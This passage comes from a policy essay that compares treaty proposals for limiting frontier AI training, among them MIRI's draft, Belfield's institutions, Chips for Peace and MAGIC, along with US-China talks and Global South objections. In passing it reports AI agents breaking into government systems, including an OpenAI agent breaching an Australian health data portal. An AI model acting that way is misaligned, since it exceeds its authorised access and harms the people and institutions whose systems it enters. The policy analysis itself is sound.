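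The comparison of the Council to the IAEA's Board of Governors in MIRI's draft agreement does little to support the Council's legitimacy. The IAEA board has 35 members, most of them non-nuclear-weapon states, and can decide by majority vote. Under the draft, member states outside the Council can join its discussions only when the Council invites them.

Defenders of the agreement can reply that non-leading states already have no say in what American and Chinese companies train. The agreement would at least stop the most dangerous work, and the United States and China would bear most of the economic loss as well as the coalition's running costs. Scher and colleagues list the loss of America's technological lead among the disadvantages. A government that takes the risk of extinction seriously would prefer an unequally managed halt to none, but one that thinks the risk is small would see two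 great powers using safety to justify taking control of a general-purpose technology.

On concentrated power, Scher and colleagues mainly answer the charge that monitoring chips and researchers would help authoritarian governments. They accept that governments could abuse these measures but think a race is worse, because it could leave between one and ten people in control of a superintelligence. This is a fair reply to someone worried about a company or a domestic police force, but less reassuring to a state worried about the Council, which would also decide when the halt ends. The conditions for lifting the restrictions might include a long record of success in making AI systems safe and a globally monitored development project, but the two founding members would settle the details, which remain open.

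The United States and China may be unwilling to sign. Scher and colleagues concede that neither was concerned enough in 2025 to halt AI development. MIRI argues that political will can appear suddenly, for example after a near miss, and proposes starting with smaller steps. The two governments would first promise not to use AI for attacks such as those on critical infrastructure, and would begin tracking their own chips. Next they would set up secure channels between senior officials and notify each other of major training runs. Only then would they negotiate limits, test inspection methods together and bring in other countries.

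### The US-China AI dialogue

The two governments have since partly taken one of these steps. After President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, they announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which provide for exchanging views on risks and benefits. The White House calls the dialogue the Super Intelligence Dialogue, after President Trump's preferred name for AI, while the Chinese text calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, Beijing said it respected the American wording.

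The incident channel needs a lot of work before it can be useful. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, said each government would first have to make its companies report serious incidents, and the two governments would then have to agree on which incidents to share. An AI agent breaking into computer systems in the other country would be a likely reason to use the channel. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the modest results of the September summit might be close to the most the relationship would allow. China is close enough to the American frontier to believe it can catch up, which makes cooperation harder.

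On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Trump and Xi's next meeting, in Shenzhen, would advance the dialogue. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. The leaders met on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI and not to let AI act autonomously in major military actions, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The Chinese account included a promise of more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough. It is unclear whether the two sides have held a separate formal session of the dialogue.

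None of the reported commitments limits training or lets one country inspect the other's data centres, whereas MIRI's agreement would require the two governments to approve each other's training runs in person. Trump used the same trip to oppose global rules that could restrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). The United States had also tightened its chip export controls days before the summit.

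The talks bear out one of MIRI's expectations, that the United States and China would deal with each other before turning to other countries. According to VOA, Australia has said that an OpenAI agent breached one of its government health data portals. Under the terms announced in September, the United States and China would alert each other to such an incident, but neither has promised to tell Australia.

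## The case for letting leading states keep what others give up

MIRI's agreement would halt frontier training everywhere. Other researchers expect it to continue but want to confine it to states that accept supervision, or to a single project. Other states would forgo this training in return for chips, models or greater safety. This comes closest to the bargain of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which most members gave up nuclear weapons and kept the right to nuclear power.

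### Belfield's four institutions

Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, sets out the fullest version of this case in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024). He describes four institutions that governments could build over years or decades, and offers them as scenarios to explore, not as a finished treaty.

Each government would start by regulating its own frontier developers. Companies would report training runs above 10^26 FLOP, assess the risks beforehand, protect their models from theft and share the results of safety tests. In time, regulators might have to approve each run and each release. Belfield based this proposal on rules that governments had adopted or were preparing in 2024, including the Biden administration's executive order. President Trump has since revoked that order, so the United States would have to replace it.

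An International AI Agency would then turn these national rules into common standards and check that states and companies follow them. It would monitor them remotely at first and might later send auditors into data centres. Like the IAEA, which both polices and promotes nuclear technology, it would also promote access to frontier AI.

Members of the Secure Chips Agreement would help enforce the agency's standards by refusing to export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any state that did not comply. They would first set up a registry of chips, which could start with reports from only six companies, and then audit suppliers. Later chips might contain features that reveal their location or let the supplier switch them off. Belfield thinks the threat would work because chips go out of date within a few years, so a state cannot stockpile enough to stay at the frontier. A state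 that lost access could regain it by complying again.

The last institution is a US-led project in which the American government, its allies and leading companies would jointly train frontier AI models. The allies Belfield has in mind include Britain, EU countries, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Canada and Australia.

So far, the scheme sorts states by compliance, a criterion any state could in principle meet. Kenya could buy chips on the same terms as Japan if it regulated AI equally well. The rule would even cover the United States, which gets most of its advanced chips from Taiwan. But Taiwan relies on American military support, so it is hard to imagine Taiwan cutting off the United States for lax regulation. The chip exporters would also have a large say in deciding who complies. In Belfield's proposal, the agency shapes the standards and helps with monitoring, but the participating states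 reassess a country that has improved its regulation. He expects the agency to consist of US allies, without China, because of antagonism between the United States and China, Chinese anger at the existing export controls and American fears of espionage.

The allied project gives some members a higher standing than others. Belfield considers giving each participant a vote but thinks the United States would more likely consult its partners and decide for itself. The computing clusters would be in the United States, guarded by American security agencies. His model is the F-35 fighter programme, which sorted allies into three tiers by how much they paid and ranked the United States above them all.

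Citizens of participating allies could send requests to a finished model running in the project's data centres. Or the project could transfer the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, to a licensed company or public body in each country, with inspectors watching for copying and dangerous modifications. Belfield compares this to a central enrichment plant that supplies fuel to power stations. China could not join, though the project might share some information with it or even accept inspections to show that the project was no threat.

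The allied project could also undermine the Secure Chips Agreement. If the project went well, chipmakers might sell it their newest chips first, or exclusively for a time, before selling any to licensed bodies in the participating states. If Brazil, for example, had accepted the agency's inspections in order to import advanced chips, the newest ones would then be reserved for a project it was not part of.

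### Who the restrictions are aimed at

Three other proposals use the language of non-proliferation, but they restrict different states. *Chips for Peace* (2024), by Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer who formerly worked at OpenAI, aims its restrictions at non-members. Membership would be open to most states that accept its rules on safety, benefit-sharing and exports. Any member could host frontier training under common safety standards, but a member that broke those standards could be expelled and lose access to frontier hardware and software. The formal division is therefore between members and non-members, although few members could afford to train frontier models.

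*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) goes further and proposes restricting the leading states too. One multinational laboratory would have the sole right to develop advanced AI. The consortium's members would ban all other training runs above a suggested threshold of 10^24 FLOP, including those by American and Chinese companies. They would also withhold AI chips and chipmaking equipment from states outside the consortium and from signatories that broke the ban. Like Bilge's proposal, this is in effect a uniform treaty with one exempt laboratory.

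MAGIC could still develop its own inner class. Hausenloy and colleagues want every state to be able to join the ban but would restrict the most advanced research to vetted specialists, and the laboratory would screen its findings before sharing them even with members. They suggest a neutral site such as Singapore but don't propose a voting rule. *Taking control* (2023), which pairs the same laboratory with a global compute cap, promises "democratic oversight" and would have world leaders and AI experts decide when innovation is safe. If those leaders came mainly from the United States and China, MAGIC would resemble MIRI's council of two, but with a laboratory.

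*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes the narrowest target for non-proliferation, "rogue actors", which it defines as terrorist groups and small pariah states. France or Brazil could keep buying chips under licence. The one international agreement it proposes, a ban on publishing the weights of models as capable as an expert virologist, would presumably apply to everyone.

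However, the same measures would affect more than rogue actors. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to license and track AI chips as they track enriched uranium, and their example of a violation is a facility in Singapore that illegally reroutes chips to China. China is neither a terrorist group nor a small state. A system that keeps chips from terrorists would also enforce American export controls against a rival. The plan does not assign anyone to decide which states are pariahs.

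The leading states would restrain each other by threatening sabotage, not by signing a treaty. If one seemed about to gain control of the world through AI, or to lose control of its AI, its rivals would hack the project or, in the extreme, bomb it. Hendrycks and colleagues call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes the position of the great powers. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) objects that such deterrence would probably slow AI progress without permanently halting it, and that it risks military escalation. This arrangement also protects only states that can carry out the sabotage. A country without serious cyber forces would have no vote in it and could not credibly threaten the others.

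| Proposal | Who may do frontier training | Main target of restrictions | What other states get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belfield | Compliant states; later perhaps only the US-led project | States that don't comply; adversaries | Chips if they comply; models if they join the project |
| O'Keefe | Members that meet safety standards | Non-members and expelled members | A choice of benefits, such as cheap model access or cash |
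| Hausenloy and colleagues | One multinational laboratory | All other developers; chip controls on non-signatories and violators | Scientific results, then a share of economic gains |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Any state whose rivals tolerate it | Terrorists and small pariah states | Licensed trade in chips |

All four are more open than what the Carnegie Endowment (2024), a Washington think tank, calls a "strategy of control", which would keep cutting-edge AI within a small club of US allies. Belfield's project is the closest to it.

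### The reasons for allowing fewer frontier developers

Political scientists have asked which kinds of control powerful states have accepted in the past. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) classifies ways of governing a technology by who governs it (companies, national governments or international bodies) and when they intervene (during development, as the technology spreads, or once it is in use).

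Whether a treaty creates tiers depends largely on when governments agree to it. Limits on development restrain the states that are furthest ahead, and rules on use can apply to all states. But a treaty that restricts only the spread of a technology divides states into those that already have it and those that don't, and the longer governments wait, the more likely they are to end up with this kind of treaty.

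Emery-Xu and colleagues find four options that might work for states' military AI. States could combine non-proliferation with norms of use ("NPT+"), monitor development intrusively in every country, or give one international body control of the cutting edge. Alternatively, one actor could pull so far ahead that it dominates the rest. Only NPT+ has a strong precedent among multilateral arrangements. Emery-Xu and colleagues know of no clear case in which the major powers restricted a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute, and the great powers have never accepted inspections as invasive as those the IAEA carries out in other countries.

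This is the best evidence that leading states will not give up a lead by treaty. It counts against the uniform caps, since advanced AI has no obvious substitute. Chemical weapons are a weaker precedent for such caps than they seem, because the armies that gave them up had other weapons to rely on. But Emery-Xu and colleagues caution that AI may spread in ways that make non-proliferation less effective than it was for nuclear weapons, and they think it is too soon to say which option is most feasible. The lack of precedent also doesn't prove that leading states would never accept uniform caps. A government that feared losing control of its own AI would have a reason for restraint that generals did not have with artillery.

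Security is another reason to have fewer projects. The research organisation RAND defines five levels of protection against the theft of model weights. Belfield reported in 2024 that no company had reached the third, which should stop criminal gangs and insiders. Keeping out foreign intelligence services requires the fourth or fifth. At those levels, staff would have to accept intrusive vetting, travel restrictions and cramped, windowless offices, which would slow research and drive people away. A company is unlikely to impose these measures unless its competitors do too. A single project under government protection could impose them, and if it had a clear lead, it would have less reason to rush its safety tests.

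Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that this level of security is achievable. At most American AI companies, they write, Chinese nationals make up a double-digit percentage of researchers, and expelling them would push that talent abroad. They would settle for security against terrorists and rogue employees. The historical record supports their doubt. Hatz cites the philosopher Toby Ord on how Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb, despite its extreme secrecy. A single project is easier to guard than ten, but one breach could expose all of its work.

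The two plans also rest on different predictions of how a rival would react. Belfield argues that Beijing would fear an allied project less than a purely American one, because Washington could hardly persuade a dozen governments to join a surprise attack in secret. Hendrycks and colleagues think a government project to build superintelligence would provoke sabotage, since it would be visible to satellites and China would act before it had to live under the results. They are arguing against a national Manhattan Project for AI, but a project on American soil, under American command and closed to China would probably look much the same to Beijing even if allies had helped pay for it.

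The argument most relevant to non-leading states is about cost. Belfield estimated that a frontier training run might reach 10^29 FLOP by 2030, which would require about 29 million H100s running for 100 days at 40% of their top speed. The infrastructure would cost hundreds of billions of dollars. Hardly any government could pay for this, so most would give up a right they had no prospect of using, and they could gain the use of models that others had paid to develop. The burden would fall on middle-group countries such as France, Japan or the United Arab Emirates, which might manage a frontier programme alone or with partners.

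### What the promises are worth

The restrictions in these schemes are much more specific than the benefits. Belfield describes the chip controls in four phases, down to the cryptographic signals that could verify a chip's location. He discusses access for countries outside the allied project in a footnote, where he considers whether poorer states might strike a deal and concludes that their bargaining power needs further research. Hausenloy and colleagues promise an equitable distribution of MAGIC's benefits but leave the mechanism for others to design. They expect the distribution to begin with scientific discoveries, such as medical breakthroughs, which cost almost nothing to share with one more country.

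O'Keefe goes furthest, proposing that the states that stand to gain most from frontier AI have a duty to contribute and that recipients help write the terms from the beginning. Recipients could choose among subsidised access to models, help adapting them to local needs, reserved computing capacity, training and cash. But he gives no amounts and admits that nobody yet knows what a just and attractive arrangement would look like.

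He also points out that if members hand over chips and weights, a recipient could leave the agreement and keep them, so the benefits must "be robust to their defection". Suppliers could instead provide access that they can switch off, but then only they could enforce the bargain. They could cut off a non-leading state the same day it broke its promise, while a recipient would have nothing comparable to withhold if a leading state stopped sharing.

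Belfield's own history of the Manhattan Project shows the danger. Britain and Canada were close allies of the United States and contributed research and scientists, but they had no say in the decisions, and the United States denied them access to the bomb after the war.

American allies have some leverage today. The Netherlands and Taiwan control essential steps in chipmaking, and Canada and France have plenty of electricity. Belfield notes that the allies could threaten to start a rival project without the United States, though he doubts that those in East Asia would risk losing American protection. The allies could also withdraw from the joint project. Most other states can't make such threats.

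One chip feature that Belfield describes might help enforce the promises. The chips would start a large training run only after several parties had approved it cryptographically, which he likens to distributing a veto. He proposes this mainly to stop smuggled chips from being useful, but it could also protect the junior partners if the project's own chips required approval from, say, Japan and the Netherlands before each run. Washington would have to agree to this, which seems unlikely because Belfield expects it to insist on making the decisions.

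A recipient might also doubt the motive for sharing. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another Washington think tank, advises the US government to support access to AI applications partly to reduce other countries' demand for their own frontier computing. CNAS (2025) also calls for safeguards to ensure that Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates do not overtake the United States in compute. Such access could be very valuable to a country that only wants good medical software, but it gives a government that hopes to train frontier models one day a reason to stay dependent.

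Whether a state can move up depends on the scheme. The Secure Chips Agreement is better than the nuclear treaty here, because a state can qualify at any time by regulating well. A rich state could probably buy a larger role in the allied project, as in the F-35 programme. But passing a test of conduct would not make an adversary an ally or give an ally the same position as the United States. The Biden administration's last chip-export rule had a similar top group, which the Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes as a small set of close US allies.

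China is the hardest case under Chips for Peace. O'Keefe leaves open whether only democracies may join, but concedes that the agreement would be seriously weaker if China built its own chip industry and remained outside. A state would thus have the best prospect of admission if it had overcome the export controls, which is an odd incentive for a non-proliferation agreement. Under MAGIC, no state could move to a higher tier because none would be allowed to train frontier models, though all could hope to place researchers in the laboratory.

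### Whether the nuclear comparison fits AI

All these schemes borrow from nuclear controls, and some specialists think this is a mistake. Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, argue that AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity, useful throughout the economy, whereas the most important use of nuclear technology is in weapons. A state would therefore lose far more by giving up AI than by giving up nuclear weapons. They prefer ordinary standard-setting, modeled on the bodies that govern civil aviation and telecommunications.

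Defenders of the schemes can reply that the limits would apply to frontier training, not to AI as a whole. Belfield expects only five to ten companies to carry out such training. Hausenloy and colleagues would not restrict specialised systems for medical imaging or fraud detection. O'Keefe would let national governments set policy for any model without dangerous capabilities. Belfield and his co-authors estimated that the most advanced AI chips make up roughly one in 400,000 of all chips.

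The reply works for a cap on training but less well for chip controls. Data centres use the same chips to run models as to train them, so withholding chips is more like withholding fuel than withholding warheads. A country that failed the agency's test would lose the means to run powerful AI at scale in its hospitals and banks, even if it had never planned to train a frontier model. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves call AI chips the currency of economic power.

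Technical limits on chips might narrow the restriction to frontier training. Training a frontier model requires thousands of chips that exchange data very quickly, while answering users' questions takes far fewer at a time. Belfield suggests selling some countries chips with slower connections between them, which they could use but not combine into a frontier cluster. Hendrycks and colleagues mention chips that need explicit authorisation to switch from running models to training them. If such chips proved hard to tamper with, suppliers could deny a state frontier training and still sell it chips for other AI uses.

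Horowitz and Kahn also deny that controlling chips can limit AI the way controlling uranium limits nuclear weapons. Nobody can build a nuclear bomb without fissile material, but AI developers can partly make up for scarce chips with better algorithms, smugglers have got advanced Nvidia chips into China, and Chinese firms will eventually learn to make their own. But Belfield notes that many steps in making AI chips depend on between one and three companies, while the sensitive goods in the nuclear trade have between six and 59 manufacturers each. He judged in 2024 that smuggling was fairly small and that China was years, if not decades, from an independent supply. Both sides can be right, since a control that eventually fails may still preserve an advantage for several years. But a treaty meant to last for decades needs more than a temporary advantage, and the advantage over China, the country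 for which the controls matter most, is likely to shrink fastest.

Horowitz and Kahn's remaining objection is that even one crude nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, whereas the value of AI rises gradually with its quality. A state that forgoes frontier AI but can use slightly older models therefore loses less than a state that forgoes the bomb, which makes the bargain easier to accept. But the bargain also prevents less, because those older models may be good enough for most military and criminal purposes. Horowitz and Kahn allow that superintelligence could change this by giving its creator a lasting advantage, but they regard it as unproven. Someone who expects superintelligence soon has much more reason to accept the nuclear comparison, and also to worry about which states are in the upper tier.

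Hatz defends the comparison on different grounds, arguing that nuclear history can provide warnings even where the technologies differ. One such warning is the Baruch Plan, a 1946 US proposal to put dangerous nuclear activities under the control of an international body. According to a RAND study that Hatz reviews, the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance and refused. The Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only after each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to stop the bomb from spreading. Belfield and O'Keefe would start with the United States and its allies and deal with China later, which risks repeating the earlier failure. Hendrycks and colleagues would answer that the United States and China can already cripple each other's AI projects, but that helps only if both governments believe it.

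## The case for heavier duties on leading states, and the Global South's objections

A fourth approach also treats the leading states separately, but gives them extra duties instead of extra rights. These states would limit training sooner, admit more inspectors, pay for the agency and share what they build. The argument for this approach draws on complaints from the Global South, the developing countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Caribbean, about who writes the rules on AI, who can still develop under them and who bears the cost.

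### Who writes the rules

On 23 September 2026 the UN Security Council held its first meeting on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. France convened it after AI agents had broken into government systems and some people in the industry had begun calling for slower development, according to *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), a post from New York University's Center on International Cooperation. Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, told the Council that developing countries could not remain "mere users of technologies designed elsewhere" or simply receive standards they had little part in shaping (The Straits Times' *At UN, developing nations call for bigger say in shaping AI future*).

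Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, made the same complaint about limits on frontier AI. He warned that pacing frontier development must not become a new form of gatekeeping, as reported in Geo News' *Pakistan urges human control over AI, warns against technological exclusion* (2026). He said a safety agenda could become a strategy of technological exclusion if a few set the pace while restrictions held others back. Because everyone would bear the risks of uncontrolled AI, he argued, "a handful of companies or capitals" should not decide how to manage them.

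This objection is strongest against treaties that give the leading states extra powers. MIRI's council of two and Belfield's US-led project both do what Dar warned against. But the objection can also apply to uniform limits. If the United States and China negotiated a text alone, other states could only accept or refuse it, however equal the wording. A government that made this objection might accept a cap of 10^24 FLOP from a conference in which it had a vote but reject the same cap from a council in which it had none. The draft on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would meet much of the objection, because it provides for a yearly conference and ten elected council seats.

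Scholars often state the objection more strongly. *Regulating AI Across Borders* (Ullah and Sohail, 2025), a Pakistani law journal article calling for a binding treaty, borrows Arthur Gwagwa's charge of "digital neo-colonialism", in which decisions made in Washington, Brussels or Beijing shape the digital future of Nairobi, Dhaka or La Paz. The charge includes Beijing even though China presents itself as an advocate for developing countries. There is also some evidence of exclusion. *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks* (Stauffacher, 2026), a paper from the ICT4Peace Foundation in Geneva, cites a UN advisory body's finding that 118 countries, most of them in the Global South, were party to none of the major international initiatives on AI governance. The figure dates from 2024, before the UN set up a forum on AI open to every member.

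### Who may still develop

A freeze on AI might also deny latecomers a technology they need. Pakistan has made this complaint about existing trade restrictions. Usman Jadoon, its deputy permanent representative at the UN, told the Security Council that the Global South would fall further behind on its development goals without fair access to new technologies and the removal of "undue restrictions". Arab News' *Pakistan calls for removal of technology restrictions to aid developing nations* cites US export controls, which limit Pakistan's access to advanced technology with possible military uses. Schemes that withhold chips from some states while others keep them would face the same complaint.

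This objection also applies to a uniform freeze, perhaps more strongly, because a freeze would fix every country's capabilities roughly where they were on the day it began. Scher and colleagues partly answer the objection by leaving current, safe AI applications available. How much that satisfies a developing country depends on whether it mainly wants to use AI or to build it.

For most poor countries, using AI probably matters more at first than training frontier models. According to The Straits Times, the World Bank said in August 2026 that AI could give developing countries a century's worth of development in a decade, while the International Monetary Fund estimated a month earlier that it could raise Sub-Saharan Africa's output by about 4% over ten years. These figures are far apart, but both come with conditions. The World Bank's conditions concern electricity, internet connections and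 skills, and a country that lacks those would gain little from permission to train a frontier model.

The freeze would do more harm the longer it lasted. Stauffacher points out that developers train their models overwhelmingly on English, Chinese and a few other languages, so the models work less well in thousands of others. MIRI's draft would still allow post-training of existing models with up to 10^23 FLOP, which should be enough to adapt many of them to another language. But its restrictions on research would slow the search for cheaper methods, which might help poor countries most.

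How much a compute cap would restrict non-leading states depends largely on where it is set. A modest national computing centre could reach 10^24 FLOP in 100 days, so a cap at that level would prevent training runs that a country such as India or Brazil could soon do. Reaching 10^26 FLOP in the same time would take about 29,000 H100s, so a cap at that level would rule out only runs that most governments could not afford anyway.

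### Who pays

The third objection is that those who created the risk should bear the cost of reducing it. It applies to every approach that leaves each state to pay its own costs. Under a uniform treaty, a country that has never trained a large model would still have to pass laws, search for chips and train inspectors to contain a danger that companies elsewhere created. If the treaty also gave leading states privileges, they would keep the benefits of the work that created the danger.

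Scholars have developed this objection more than governments have. Ullah and Sohail, citing Aníbal Monasterio Astobiza, argue that the Global South already bears a disproportionate share of AI's burdens through hidden labour and the extraction of its resources. Their complaint is about the existing AI industry, but the same reasoning could extend to the cost of preventing a catastrophe. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, came close to this argument in September 2026 when he compared AI with climate change, where poor countries have long asked rich ones to pay for past emissions. He called for developing countries to have an equal voice on both subjects but did not ask anyone to pay.

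Responsibility is also harder to measure for AI than for climate change. Past emissions are still in the atmosphere, and scientists can estimate each country's share. The danger from superintelligence lies mostly in models that nobody has trained yet. A state's past training compute shows how much AI development its companies have done, but much of that compute went into models that caused no serious harm. Researchers in many countries also published the methods, and Taiwanese factories made the chips. A drafter would find it much easier to assign duties according to states' present capacity.

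### What governments have asked for

Governments have made many requests about access and participation in AI, but have taken very few positions on limiting training compute.

China's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 called for all countries to have equal rights to develop and use AI and for developing countries to have a stronger voice. It also opposed exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' AI development and coercive measures that disrupt the supply chain, an obvious reference to US chip controls. China's Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 proposed practical help, including digital infrastructure, open-source cooperation and training for developing countries. Both documents support assessing AI according to risk, but neither proposes a compute cap. China's appeal for equal rights also serves its own interests, because the export controls it opposes are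 aimed mainly at China.

The BRICS group, which includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, issued a leaders' statement on AI governance in Rio de Janeiro in July 2025. The leaders wanted a central role for the UN, respect for national sovereignty and attention to the needs of the Global South, but did not endorse limits on training. Wider access, rather than compute caps, was a main theme of India's AI Impact Summit, held in New Delhi in February 2026. The summit had one working group on "democratizing AI resources" and another on safe and trusted AI.

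The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva in 2026, gives every member state a place to discuss these questions but has no power to set limits. Before the meeting, NYU CIC's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) proposed two global frameworks, one for evaluating frontier models and one for capacity and access, partly to address gaps that member states had identified. Together they would link safety work to help for poorer countries, but this was a think tank's suggestion rather than an agreed outcome.

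Some developing countries have asked for regulation as well as access. At a Security Council debate in September 2025, Somalia's president, Hassan Sheikh Mohamud, called for urgent international regulation of AI, according to allAfrica's *Somali President Urges Global AI Regulations At UN Security Council Debate*. A year later, Belize's prime minister, John Briceño, said that poorly governed AI could expose critical systems and leave developing countries dependent on rules made elsewhere. Neither leader is reported to have proposed a specific limit on compute.

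Pakistan has come closest to a position on limits. Geo News reports that Dar, who also warned about gatekeeping, said humans must stay in control of "limiting the speed and nature" of AI systems' future capabilities. He seems to accept restrictions in principle, provided that all states can help decide them in UN forums. In November 2026 another Pakistani diplomat, Syed Haider Shah, asked the Council for restraint in the military use of AI and for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. According to Anews' *Nuclear weapons must remain under human control* (2026), he also wanted all UN members to take part in developing technologies that matter to all humanity. Pakistan, which has nuclear weapons, was asking for limits on how armed forces use AI, not on how much compute a company may use to train it.

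The day before Shah spoke, Barbados and the UN held a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, where Guterres urged governments to begin discussing a multilateral framework for AI risks (allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026)). Barbados's decision to co-host suggests that the leading states are not the only ones worried about AI safety, but Guterres did not ask governments to support any particular limit.

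AI came up in 128 of the 194 speeches at the General Assembly's annual debate in September 2026, up from five in 2022. Few governments can still be unaware of the subject, but most have said nothing about a compute cap, so neither its supporters nor its opponents can count those states on their side.

### The divisions within the Global South

Developing countries also differ in what they want from AI governance. In *The Differentiated Global South*, a report from Fudan University in Shanghai, Cai and Guan (2026) sort these countries by capability and by aims. They assess capability by infrastructure, research, capital, skills and regulatory institutions, and infer what governments want from national strategies, draft laws, budgets and patterns of cooperation.

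They describe four types of state. Most members of the African Union put development first. The Southeast Asian states of ASEAN balance competing sets of outside rules. India, Brazil, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates seek more technological and regulatory autonomy. Pacific and Caribbean island states work mainly through regional and multilateral organisations, and many rely on ready-made regulations.

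These types would probably disagree about a compute treaty. A low cap would restrict the autonomy-seeking states most, because some of them may soon have the money and chips to exceed it. They also have the most to lose from permanent tiers, and India has already refused to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty on such terms. The cap would change little for an island state with hardly any AI chips, but that state might struggle to write the necessary laws or staff an inspectorate, so it would need technical help more than permission to train a larger model.

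The same differences complicate any concession to "developing countries" as a class. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates can afford large data centres, so it would be odd to charge them the same reduced dues as Somalia. Cai and Guan do not expect the Global South to become a third power in AI governance soon. They think its members are more likely to cooperate loosely on particular problems, such as open models, data in local languages and the price of computing.

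Cai and Guan also disagree with the diplomats about what inclusion requires. Wagner and Dar asked for a larger part in making the rules. Cai and Guan argue that adding developing countries to a list of signatories is easy, and that real inclusion means enabling them to evaluate models, build datasets and get computing power. A delegate who cannot check a company's safety claims has to take them on trust when voting. But technical help alone would not satisfy Dar, since a country with excellent evaluators and no vote could identify a bad decision but not stop it. The two demands support each other, though a treaty could easily meet one and neglect the other.

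### Turning differentiated responsibilities into clauses

Proposals for heavier duties on leading states usually rest on the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities. The 1992 Rio Declaration on Environment and Development based that principle on countries' different contributions to environmental damage and on the technology and money that developed countries command. Applied to AI, the first ground would assign duties according to the risks a state has created, and the second according to what it can now do.

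Ullah and Sohail apply the principle to an AI treaty. General obligations would bind every member, but each would take on commitments suited to its capacity. Sector-specific annexes would cover areas such as autonomous weapons. An independent Global AI Observatory would monitor risks, review compliance and help poorer members build expertise. A fund would support AI capacity in developing countries, as the Green Climate Fund supports climate projects there. Ullah and Sohail address AI regulation in general, including bias and surveillance, and do not discuss training caps.

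Their main model is the Paris Agreement, under which each state decides its own contribution. This approach suits climate policy better than it suits a compute cap. Emissions from many countries add up, so one country's weak target makes the problem only a little worse. But if a single training run could produce a system that nobody can control, one country with a weak target could undo the efforts of all the others. *AI needs its own Paris Agreement*, an article in the Australian policy journal Pearls and Irritations, partly allows for this by adding testing, limits and verification to Paris-style flexible commitments.

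A treaty on frontier AI could keep one cap for everyone and vary the duties around it. The clauses might look like this:

| Matter | Duty of every member | Additional duty of a leading state |
|---|---|---|
| Training | No run above the cap once the treaty is in force | Observe the cap from the day of signature |
| Inspections | Declare large clusters and admit inspectors | Host resident inspectors at the largest sites |
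| Money | Pay a small minimum | Pay the rest, in proportion to its AI chips |
| Access | Protect shared models from theft and misuse | Supply models and computing at cost |
| Expertise | Appoint a national contact | Train evaluators from members that have none |

The criterion used in the funding clause can greatly change what each state owes. In the invented treaty between Arland, Borland and Corland, Arland has a million AI chips, Borland has 20,000 and Corland has 200. If the agency cost $100 million a year and each state paid by its share of the chips, Arland would owe about $98 million, Borland just under $2 million and Corland about $20,000. If they instead paid by responsibility, measured by past frontier training, and only Arland had done any, Arland would pay everything. If Borland then bought another million chips, it would immediately owe about half the budget under the chip rule,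 but nothing under the responsibility rule until it used them for frontier training.

In practice, states would dispute which criterion should decide who carries the heavier duties. The 1992 climate convention gives its heaviest duties to a list of developed countries that does not include China, so copying that list would put a leading AI state in the lighter class. A count of AI chips would put China in the heavier class. Cai and Guan, using Stanford University's AI Index, put private AI investment in 2025 at $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, so dues proportional to private investment would make the United States pay 23 times as much as China. That measure omits state funding, which is important in China.

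Some existing proposals already include heavier duties for leading states. PauseAI, for example, calls on the United States to pause without waiting for a treaty. Scher and colleagues would have the two Council members pay the coalition's regular budget, so the states that pay more would also have more say in its decisions. Advocates of differentiated responsibilities do not usually have this arrangement in mind.

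Stauffacher would apply binding duties only to systems trained with at least 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP that also showed capabilities well beyond earlier models. Below that level, countries would cooperate voluntarily on matters such as testing methods and otherwise make their own rules. The proposal is based on banking regulation after the 2008 financial crisis, when governments agreed on extra requirements for banks whose failure would endanger the whole financial system and left other banks to national regulators. American, Chinese and European developers would face the same duties, but a country without frontier developers would have almost none.

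This approach meets much of the development objection without naming any state. It is also far more permissive than the drafts that seek to halt frontier training. Its lower figure is 100 times the cap in MIRI's agreement, so someone who thinks danger begins near 10^24 FLOP would see the freedom it leaves to states as the main problem. Because capabilities are hard to predict, a treaty meant to prevent a dangerous training run would also need to apply some duties before anyone could carry out the capability test.

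### Access as compensation

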